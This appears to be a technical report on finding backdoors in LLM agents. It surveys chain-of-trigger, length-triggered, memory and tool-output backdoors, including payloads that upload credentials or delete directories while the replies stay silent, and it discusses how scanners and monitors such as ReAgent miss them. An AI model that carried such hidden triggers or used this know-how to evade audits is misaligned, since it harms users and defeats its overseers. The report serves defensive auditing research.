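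None of these checks identifies the trigger, and all the edited models came from versions of one attack on three base models. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. That objection applies to the classifier, which was trained and tested on the same family of edits. Papailiopoulos himself thinks reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

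### A chain of triggers across steps

An attacker can make accidental activation less likely by requiring several triggers in order. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, built a backdoor of this kind. Let q be the user's request, oᵢ the observation after the agent's i-th action, and T₁, T₂ and so on the triggers. The agent takes its k-th malicious action only if

T₁ is in q, T₂ is in o₁, …, and Tₖ is in oₖ₋₁

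If the next trigger is missing or out of order, the agent takes a rollback action that stops the chain and returns the agent to the user's task.

The experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the attacker aimed to make the agent buy the most expensive item. The first trigger was the meaningless string "tq" in the user's request. Qiu and colleagues chose the others by following the path to that item and picking distinctive words from the pages along the way. Each malicious action therefore takes the agent to a page that already contains the next trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the shop.

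The training data included complete chains, broken chains, chains in the wrong order and normal shopping. Qiu and colleagues tested a three-step chain on 393 shopping transcripts, using four text models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack success rate was close to 100% with the full chain, and the agents almost never took a malicious action when part of it was missing. A model that reads images as well as text gave similar results.

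The backdoored agents also did normal shopping tasks as well as before, and sometimes better. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which taught the agents to handle unexpected pages. A buyer comparing models by test scores might therefore prefer a backdoored one.

The later triggers are almost useless to an auditor on their own. If the auditor pastes a word from the second page into an ordinary request, the agent should at most roll back. The first trigger, "tq", is a better target because the first malicious action depends on it alone. An auditor who found "tq" and ran the agent in the same shop would also encounter the remaining triggers, since the agent's own actions lead to them.

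This advantage disappears if the auditor tests the agent in a different environment, where the later triggers never appear. The first action may also look harmless. Opening a page of expensive products is normal for a shopping agent, and only the final purchase shows that something is wrong.

### A trigger with no string

MetaBackdoor, an attack published in May 2026 by researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, uses the length of the input as its trigger. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, an attacker can plant the backdoor with as few as 90 training examples that pair long inputs with malicious outputs. The model then produces the malicious output whenever its input passes a certain length, whatever the input contains.

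The payload can be text or an action. In the text version, the model prints its system prompt word for word, even when the prompt is made of random characters that it never saw in training. In one demonstration of the action version, the model wrote a call to a fake email tool with the conversation history as the message in 75% of trials where the conversation was longer than 700 tokens. The researchers call this a proof of concept and say its reliability depends on the model, how it picks tokens and the format of its tool calls.

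Length suits agents as a trigger because a transcript grows with every step, so a user who does nothing unusual will eventually cross the threshold. But 700 tokens would be too low for a coding agent, whose first few tool outputs can easily be longer than that. The backdoor would fire in almost every task, and someone would soon notice. An attacker would need a much higher threshold, and the 75% figure doesn't show how well a model could learn one.

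A search over tokens cannot find a trigger that depends on input length. At best, it might return some long text that works because it is long, and the auditor could easily mistake its words for the trigger. The right test is to vary the input's length while keeping its meaning the same, which the researchers say will expose the backdoor. This is easy if the auditor already suspects length, but it is hard to know which property to vary, since an attacker might also use the number of tool calls or the share of the transcript that is code.

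The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own clean data will remove a backdoor.

### Triggers that persist or come in pieces

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the stage at which the trigger enters: in the agent's plan, in something it retrieves from memory, or in what a tool returns. Text from any of these stages stays in the transcript, so a trigger that enters once can set off the payload many steps later, unless the harness shortens the transcript.

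*BackdoorAgent* reports average attack success rates of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks on agents built on GPT models. The abstract describes these figures as how often triggers persist, but the results list them as attack success rates. They match the averages of the individual rates for two GPT models on three tasks, which were answering questions, writing code and driving a simulated vehicle. They therefore don't measure how long the triggers lasted. They also leave out a web-browsing task, in which none of the six attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

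The tool figure also combines two attacks with very different results. On the GPT models, AdvAgent succeeded 88% of the time on average and *DemonAgent* (2025) only 33%. Broadly, *DemonAgent* encodes its malicious content to look harmless and splits it into pieces that do little separately. An auditor who recovered one piece might see no effect and discard it. If the encoding changes between sessions, even the complete string might never appear again.

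The disguise may have made the attack somewhat less reliable, but the task mattered more. Across the ten models that Feng and colleagues tested on both tasks, *DemonAgent* succeeded in 4% to 17% of coding tasks, where the payload was a destructive operation such as deleting a database. In the driving task, where the payload was an unsafe manoeuvre such as a sudden stop, it succeeded at least half the time for nine of the ten models. Feng and colleagues think driving is more vulnerable because each altered step changes the situation the agent faces next, so small disturbances accumulate.

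### Planted triggers and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. This can resemble an observation trigger, because both involve text in a tool output and can lead to a harmful action. But the injected text contains the instructions for that action, so it can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. A planted trigger can be an ordinary phrase such as "connection refused", because the harmful command is already in the model's weights.

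Zeng and colleagues note that a defender who controls the agent's context can look for injected instructions and remove them, but such a filter would miss an error message because it contains no instruction. Removing every refused connection from the transcript would also prevent the agent from doing its job.

The clean-control check described earlier can usually distinguish a backdoor trigger from a prompt injection. If the same transcript makes both the suspect model and the clean model run the harmful command, the tool output probably contains a prompt injection.

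By this standard, most of the attacks in *BackdoorAgent* are closer to prompt injection than to the backdoors in the rest of this report. Feng and colleagues implemented each of the seven attacks by changing one component of a running agent. Six of them, including *DemonAgent*, ran on closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose weights the researchers presumably did not change. If so, the trigger and the harmful content were in the agent's memory, tools or instructions.

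These attacks can be just as effective and hard to notice. AgentPoison, which plants malicious entries in an agent's memory, succeeded in 98% of coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, while the agent's accuracy fell only from 59% to 57%. But if nobody changed the model, trigger inversion can't recover the trigger from its weights, and the auditor has to inspect the memory instead.

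## Running trigger inversion on tool outputs, files and transcripts

Nobody appears to have published a test of trigger inversion on a backdoored agent. BAIT flagged one backdoored agent model, but it recovers payloads, not triggers. Most of this section is therefore inferred from how the methods work on chat models and classifiers, and the cost figures are calculated rather than measured.

### The closest published tests

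In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to detect a backdoored agent. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, on software-engineering conversations. When the system prompt gives the year as 2026, the models make the tool call the user needs and a second one that uploads the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. When they chose the most probable token at each step, their replies never mentioned the upload.

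| Detector | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every copy of the one payload tested; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sample at high temperature, without the trigger | Weights, and a way to recognise the bad call | Payload in about 2% to 4% of samples; none in 12,000 samples from clean fine-tunes |
| Measure how far the weights moved from the base model | Base model, and a clean fine-tune made with the same recipe | Poisoned models moved 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as clean ones |
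| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | Clean fine-tune | No reliable difference |

None of these detectors looks for the trigger, although this trigger would probably be easy to find. The year always appears in the same place in the system prompt, so an auditor could try all 100 years of the century. The auditor would have to watch the tool calls, because the replies look normal.

High-temperature sampling could also reveal a payload to use in a trigger search. Pallakonda and colleagues detected the payload by searching for a string they already knew. An auditor who didn't know it could look for identical tool calls in unrelated tasks, since an upload to the same address in 20 of 1,000 tasks would stand out. Extra reinforcement learning made the payload leak somewhat less often.

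*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) puts the trigger in the tool output. When the backdoored coding agent comes across the meaningless string "cf7731trigger" in a file name or a file's contents during an ordinary task, it issues a harmful command, such as one that deletes the working directory. On five code repositories that were not in the training data, the average attack success rate was 84% to 95% at the higher of two poisoning levels. The experiments don't include any attempt to recover the trigger, but they show several things an auditor would have to get right.

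### What the search would cost

The simplest search to adapt is the token look-up that Hughes and colleagues ran on chat models. It inserts each of about 24,000 candidates into about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million runs. If each prompt is 100 tokens long, the model reads 360 million tokens. An agent's transcript can easily reach 30,000 tokens, and at that length the model would read 108 billion tokens, or 300 times as many.

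Caching can avoid much of this computation. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal values for the text before the candidate don't depend on the candidate. The auditor can compute them once for each transcript and reuse them. If the candidate is 1,000 tokens from the end, the 3.6 million runs process 3.6 billion new tokens, ten times the chat figure. If the candidate is near the start, caching saves almost nothing. The new tokens also have to attend to all the cached ones, so running time falls by less than the token count does.

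The auditor may not need 150 transcripts for every candidate either. Hughes and colleagues needed many prompts partly because their models often misbehaved without the trigger. The agents in *SilentCall* produced the payload on at most 0.6% of untriggered requests at the lowest temperature, so one or two appearances are informative. If a trigger works a third of the time, which is close to the lowest average that Syros and colleagues report on new repositories, ten independent runs have a 98% chance of producing the payload at least once. A first pass with ten transcripts per candidate takes 240,000 runs, and only the candidates that produce the payload need further tests.

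Tool outputs also let the auditor test many candidates at once, which would look odd in a chat prompt. A directory listing can contain 100 file names, so the whole list of 24,000 candidates fits into 240 listings. Testing each listing with all 150 transcripts takes 36,000 runs and about 1.1 billion tokens without caching, only three times as many tokens as the chat search. When a listing sets off the payload, the auditor repeatedly splits it in half and finds the responsible name in about seven rounds.

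This shortcut is untested, and it could fail if a hundred strange file names distract the agent or if one candidate suppresses the effect of another. It also only covers triggers in file names, so the auditor would have to repeat the search with candidates inside files and error messages.

### Where to put the candidate

The pruning paper discussed earlier concluded that a trigger's position matters little in chat prompts, although one of its triggers worked far less often at the end of the prompt. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on long transcripts, where there are reasons to expect position to matter more.

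One reason is that, in the training data Syros and colleagues built, the harmful command always comes in the turn right after the tool output with the trigger. An auditor who inserts the same string into an older tool output creates a transcript in which the agent has already read the trigger and continued its task. The model wasn't trained to react late, so it may do nothing. The best place for a candidate trigger is probably the most recent tool output. Testing there also takes the least compute, because the auditor can cache everything before it. A search limited to that position would miss a backdoor that the attacker trained to act in a later turn.

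Whether a backdoor works also depends on the surrounding task. At the lower poisoning level, the backdoors in *Kerkoporta* worked on 86% to 100% of held-out tasks similar to the training data, but on only 33% to 63% of tasks in new repositories, on average. An auditor doesn't know what the training tasks looked like, so a correct candidate trigger may fail in many of the auditor's transcripts. Testing candidates in transcripts from several projects would reduce the risk of missing it.

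The software around the model, called the harness, can also determine whether a trigger works. Syros and colleagues trained their main models on transcripts in the format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them in other harnesses without further training.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91% | 77% | 63% |

They also trained versions that respond to the string only if the harness offers a tool called CronList. With that tool present, the attack success rate was 63% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one. Without it, both rates were zero. An auditor might well remove unused tools to shorten the prompt, and Syros and colleagues cut about 40 tools to a small subset for their own tests. For these models, removing CronList would hide the backdoor even from someone who already had the trigger string.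 The audit should therefore use the full tool list of the harness the agent will use.

### What a candidate can look like

A candidate trigger for a tool output has to be text that a tool could return. File names can't contain certain characters, and a harness that puts results into a structured format may escape quotation marks or line breaks with backslashes. The tokenizer may then split the string differently, so the model may never receive the token sequence that scored well in the search. After each change, an auditor who uses GCG should convert the candidate to text, pass it through the harness and score the result.

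These restrictions also help by suggesting where to look. For an event such as a refused connection, error messages, file names, host names and package names from real logs are better candidates than random vocabulary tokens, and they include phrases. Li and colleagues counted around 900 million possible two-token triggers for BABI. A list of common error messages would be far shorter, but it would miss a private name that only the attacker's intended victim uses.

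Some triggers are sets of values. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose system prompt records the user's name, location and IP address. One backdoor responds to the city of Reykjavik, another to any address in the block 172.29.0.0/16, and others to the language or formality of the request. That block contains 65,536 addresses, and IPv4 has 65,536 blocks of that size, so testing one address from each would find the backdoor with fewer than three times as many candidates as the token look-up. The auditor would then have to try neighbouring addresses to discover that the trigger is the whole block. An ordinary search over tokens would mostly test text that could never appear in the IP address field.

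### How to score an action

An auditor can look for the payload in a chat model's reply, but has to read an agent's tool calls. If the payload comes in the next step, a recorded transcript is enough, because the auditor can inspect the next call without running it. If it comes several steps later, the agent has to keep working and get responses to its calls. Real tools would be dangerous, so the auditor needs simulated tools or a sealed environment that resets after every run. This can cost far more than the tokens, since each candidate trigger may require a complete task.

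The score should count harmful calls even if they fail, because failed calls are still useful evidence. Syros and colleagues distinguish the emit rate, the share of runs in which the model writes the harmful call, from the attack success rate, the share in which the call has its intended effect. For one payload in the smaller model, the emit rate was 41% and the attack success rate was 33%, because the model sometimes made mistakes in the command.

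An auditor who doesn't know the payload needs a way to recognise harmful tool calls. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small classifier that takes about 4 milliseconds per call, so it could check one call from each of 3.6 million runs in four hours, but it wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate calls. Adding a language model that reads the conversation reduced this to 1.73% but raised the average time to 520 milliseconds per call, so the same search would take about 22 days on one machine. The combined system would still flag about 62,000 legitimate calls, so the auditor should look for candidate triggers that raise the flag rate instead of investigating every flag.

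The detection figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every malicious call in the test had the same payload. A different payload might look less dangerous. For example, if the agent buys one brand of shoe whenever a trigger string appears, no single purchase is suspicious, and the auditor can find the pattern only by comparing purchases over many runs.

### Adapting the Microsoft scanner

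The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues makes few assumptions about the payload, which would be useful for agents, but most of its steps would need changes. Its leak step gives the model the template tokens that come before a user's message. To look for a trigger in a tool output, the scanner could instead supply the tokens that come before a tool result, so that the model writes a tool result, though nobody seems to have tested this.

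It may well fail on the two kinds of agent described above. Pallakonda et al. and Syros et al. computed the fine-tuning loss only on the assistant's turns, so their models learned to respond to the system prompt or the tool output but weren't directly trained to write it. An auditor could start the assistant's turn instead, which might leak the payload and the reasoning that comes before it. In *Kerkoporta*, the model acknowledges in that reasoning that a trigger is present, but it doesn't have to repeat the string.

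There is also less poisoned data to leak. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments contained the trigger. Syros and colleagues list poisoning rates of 25% and 50%, but they calculate these relative to the clean examples and then add a trigger-free copy of every poisoned one, so poisoned examples make up about 17% or 25% of the final training set. A Lazarus model has no poisoned examples.

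The scanner's loss function could still rank candidates that the auditor got from elsewhere, but its attention term would be almost useless without adjustment. This term rates a candidate as more suspicious when it receives less attention. Each token's attention to the text before it adds up to a fixed total. If that attention were spread evenly, each token of a five-token candidate would receive an average of about 0.03 in front of a 100-token prompt, but only 0.0003 in front of a 30,000-token transcript. Attention to a planted trigger can't be far below 0.0003, so the term could hardly affect the ranking.

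The formula also places the candidate at the start of the text. When the candidate is in the middle of a transcript, the tokens before it can't attend to it, so including them would lower the average for every string. A better version would average over only the few hundred tokens after the candidate and compare the result with the averages for random strings in the same place.

The other two terms also have problems. The entropy term is meant to detect unusually predictable output, but the fixed format of a tool call is always predictable. The divergence term is meant to detect a large change from the normal response, but a harmless error message should also change what an agent does next. Both terms would probably work better if they were computed only on the contents of the command.

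For reasoning models, Bullwinkel and colleagues computed these terms on the text after the model's thoughts, which they found repetitive. That would require the scanner to generate the whole thought before scoring anything. It would also skip the acknowledgement in *Kerkoporta*, which may be the clearest sign of the backdoor.

Feng and colleagues offer some evidence that signals of this kind weaken in agents. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the attacker's intended tokens and to other tokens during multi-step tasks. The intended tokens had only slightly higher probabilities on average, and the difference varied between settings. However, most of their attacks probably left the weights unchanged, so the result is weaker evidence about planted triggers.

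### Adapting the other searches

GCG may have to target the long thought that the model writes before a tool call, as well as the complete call in the harness's format. The attack can depend on this thought. When Syros and colleagues removed the acknowledgement of the trigger from the training data, the attack success rate on new repositories fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to zero in the larger one.

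These models were trained without the acknowledgement, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if an auditor skips it in a model that learned to write it. If the auditor forces the tool call immediately, the real trigger may score poorly because such a model has learned to produce the payload after the thought. If the auditor includes a thought, they have to guess its wording. They could instead let the model write its own thought for each candidate trigger, but that adds hundreds of tokens to every evaluation.

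BAIT looks more promising for agents whose payload is a fixed command. When the *Kerkoporta* agents produced a payload on new repositories, they copied it perfectly in 11 of the 12 settings. An auditor could start a tool call, try each possible first token of the command, and check whether the model generates the rest with high confidence. The confidence score should exclude the tool's name and punctuation, which would otherwise make clean agents look suspicious. BAIT would have more trouble with a payload that depends on the task, such as deleting whichever table the user asked to update.

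The searches that Li and colleagues designed for classifiers need a short list of outputs. If an agent has separate tools for reading, buying and deleting, the auditor might be able to use each tool's name as an output label. But a coding agent does most of its work through one shell tool, so harmless and harmful commands would have the same label.

### Reading the weights

Khilar's method and related ones have an advantage here because they don't process transcripts, so they need the same amount of compute whether the trigger was in a short question or a 30,000-token record.

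These methods should also work when the loss is computed only on the assistant's turns. The model is then not trained to write the trigger, but the payload still depends on the trigger's tokens, so by the explanation of ΔW given earlier, those tokens should still leave a trace in the weights.

The method would still return single tokens, but an agent's trigger may be a phrase or a range of addresses. Khilar's filter would discard "2026", the trigger in *SilentCall*, because it contains no letters. It might keep a piece of "cf7731trigger", depending on how the tokenizer divides it. The full method has worked only on models with up to about half a billion parameters, and the agents above have four to nine billion. The explanation based on training doesn't apply to a Lazarus model, so nobody knows whether the edited neurons would reveal the trigger in the same way.

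A single token could still save a lot of work. If analysis of the weights suggests "refused", the auditor can collect every error message that contains that word and test only those.

### Chains of triggers

Qiu and colleagues built a backdoor that activates only when several triggers appear in a particular order. A list of 24,000 strings contains 576 million ordered pairs, so an auditor who tested each pair on 150 transcripts would need about 86 billion runs.

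The auditor can search for the triggers one at a time because each trigger in the chain sets off its own harmful action. The auditor tests 24,000 candidates to find the first trigger, lets the agent take the first harmful action, and then tests another 24,000 candidates in the tool output that follows. The two searches need 48,000 candidates and 7.2 million runs, 12,000 times fewer than testing every pair. For a chain of k triggers and a list of n candidates, the number of tests falls from nᵏ to kn.

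This works only if the auditor can recognise the first harmful action. In the shopping experiments, that action may look normal in any single run, but the auditor could notice that one string makes the agent open a particular page far more often than other strings do.

The auditor might also find the later triggers by searching for strings that make the agent take the rollback action unusually often. Normal agents also turn back from irrelevant pages, so this search alone would produce only candidate triggers.

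The saving disappears if the model does nothing until all the conditions hold. The CronList versions of *Kerkoporta* work this way, since neither the string nor the tool has any effect alone. An auditor can still manage that case because only a few harnesses are in common use, and testing 24,000 strings in three harnesses takes 72,000 combinations. If the trigger were two arbitrary strings that work only together, the auditor would again face 576 million pairs.

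### Why the search needs a clean control

A search for tool outputs that lead to a harmful command will tend to find prompt injections, for the same reason that GCG found jailbreaks in chat models. Nothing in the search favors the attacker's string over an instruction such as "delete this directory before you continue", and if the instruction works more often, the search will tend to favor the instruction.

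The auditor therefore has to repeat each successful run with a clean model, using the same transcript and tools. Removing candidates that contain instructions would help, but it isn't enough, because a message such as "disk full" contains no instruction and might still lead a clean agent to delete files.

The control must be able to carry out the injected instruction. A base model may ignore an injection because it can't use the tools properly, and the auditor would mistake that injection for a planted trigger. In *SilentCall*, the four-billion-parameter base model made the correct tool call in 57% of ordinary conversations, compared with 88% for the clean fine-tune. The best control is a clean model fine-tuned for the same work. When none exists, the auditor could use a different model of similar ability and check that it follows a few obvious injections.

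### Conditions outside the weights

In the cases so far, the trigger appears in the transcript and the model's response to it is stored in the weights. Agents also keep notes, files and databases between sessions, and part of the trigger condition may be stored there. Suppose an agent's memory contains an instruction to forward any invoice to an outside address. A search that runs the agent with its memory attached might find that the word "invoice" leads to a leak. A search on the model alone would find nothing, because the link between the word and the leak is in the memory, not the weights.

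The trigger condition can also be split across sessions, or between the model and a tool. An agent could write a marker to a file when it sees one string, and misbehave in a later session when it reads the marker. The weights contain the response to the marker, so inversion could recover the marker if the auditor inserts candidates where the agent reads its files. That search wouldn't show how the marker got into the file. Similarly, a tampered tool might return the trigger only on certain machines. The auditor could recover the trigger from the model but would have to read the tool's code to learn when the tool returns it.

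Swapping the model and the memory separately can show where the condition is. The outcomes below follow from the definitions, provided each result is consistent over repeated runs.

| Suspect model, agent's memory | Suspect model, empty memory | Clean model, agent's memory | Likely location of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Payload | No payload | Weights |
| Payload | No payload | Payload | Memory |
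| Payload | No payload | No payload | Split between weights and memory |
| Payload | Payload | Payload | An injected instruction in the transcript, or ordinary behaviour |

The same test works on a file, a database or a tool instead of the memory. It is harder when the agent changes its memory during the task, so the auditor should restore the original copy before each run.

### Comparing the weights with the original

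An auditor who can't find a trigger may still find signs of tampering. If someone republishes a well-known model and claims not to have changed it, the auditor can compare the file with the original. Any unexplained difference is suspicious, even if it affects fewer than ten neurons, as in Lazarus.

The comparison is much harder when the publisher openly fine-tuned the model, because all fine-tuning changes the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and took the highest value across all blocks of weights.

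| Model | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

The poisoned model's weights changed more than the clean model's at both sizes, even when Pallakonda and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps. But the clean eight-billion-parameter model's weights changed about four times as much as those of the poisoned four-billion-parameter model, so no single cut-off would work for both sizes. The auditor also has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, which the publisher may have misdescribed. The test involves only one trigger and one payload, and an auditor can't identify either from a large change in the weights.

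### Checking the agent while it works

The other substitute is to look for the payload as the agent runs. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li et al.) presents ReAgent, which uses the suspect agent's own language model for two checks. At each step, it checks whether the action matches the thought that came before it. After the task, the model reconstructs the user's instruction from the thoughts alone, and ReAgent compares the result with the real instruction.

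Together, the two checks make it hard for an attacker to avoid detection. If the agent thinks "I need to find the file" and then deletes it, the first check should flag the mismatch. If the agent also thinks about deleting the file, the reconstructed instruction will probably mention deletion, which the user never requested.

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents built with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. In half of the attacks, the harmful behaviour appeared only in the agent's actions, and in the other half it also appeared in the agent's thoughts. The ranges cover all three models and both kinds of attack.

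| Task | Trigger | Attacks that ReAgent missed | Normal behaviour wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| File operations | ".txt" | 24% to 47% | 3% to 6% |
| Database | "update" | 2% to 33% | 5% to 10% |
| Online shopping | "sneaker" | 10% to 48% | 12% to 24% |

With GPT-4o on file operations, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of normal behaviour. These are useful results for a method that needs neither the trigger nor a clean model, but a missed deletion can be permanent. The second check also runs only after the agent has finished, too late to prevent the damage.

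The shopping backdoor was difficult for ReAgent to detect because the payload made the agent choose Adidas whenever the user asked for sneakers. That choice satisfies the request, so there may be no inconsistency to find. ReAgent did notice the brand in one worked example, but Li and colleagues list this kind of payload as a limitation.

All the triggers in these tests were in the user's instruction. ReAgent doesn't use the trigger, so it should also work when the trigger is in a tool output. But a surprising tool output can give a clean agent good reason to change its plan, which might cause more false alarms. The monitor in *SilentCall* avoids this problem by judging each call separately, but its false alarms accumulate. If each call has an independent 1.73% chance of being wrongly flagged, a clean agent that makes 100 calls has about an 83% chance of at least one false alarm.

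A monitor could also make trigger inversion much easier, because once it catches a harmful call, the auditor can search a transcript that almost certainly contains the trigger instead of guessing candidates. The auditor can replace half of the text before the call with neutral text, run the model again, and keep whichever half still produces the payload. If the trigger is one short string, about 15 rounds are enough to locate it among 30,000 tokens, though each round needs several runs in case the payload doesn't appear every time. If neither half produces the payload alone, the trigger probably has parts in both, and the auditor can remove smaller pieces one at a time.
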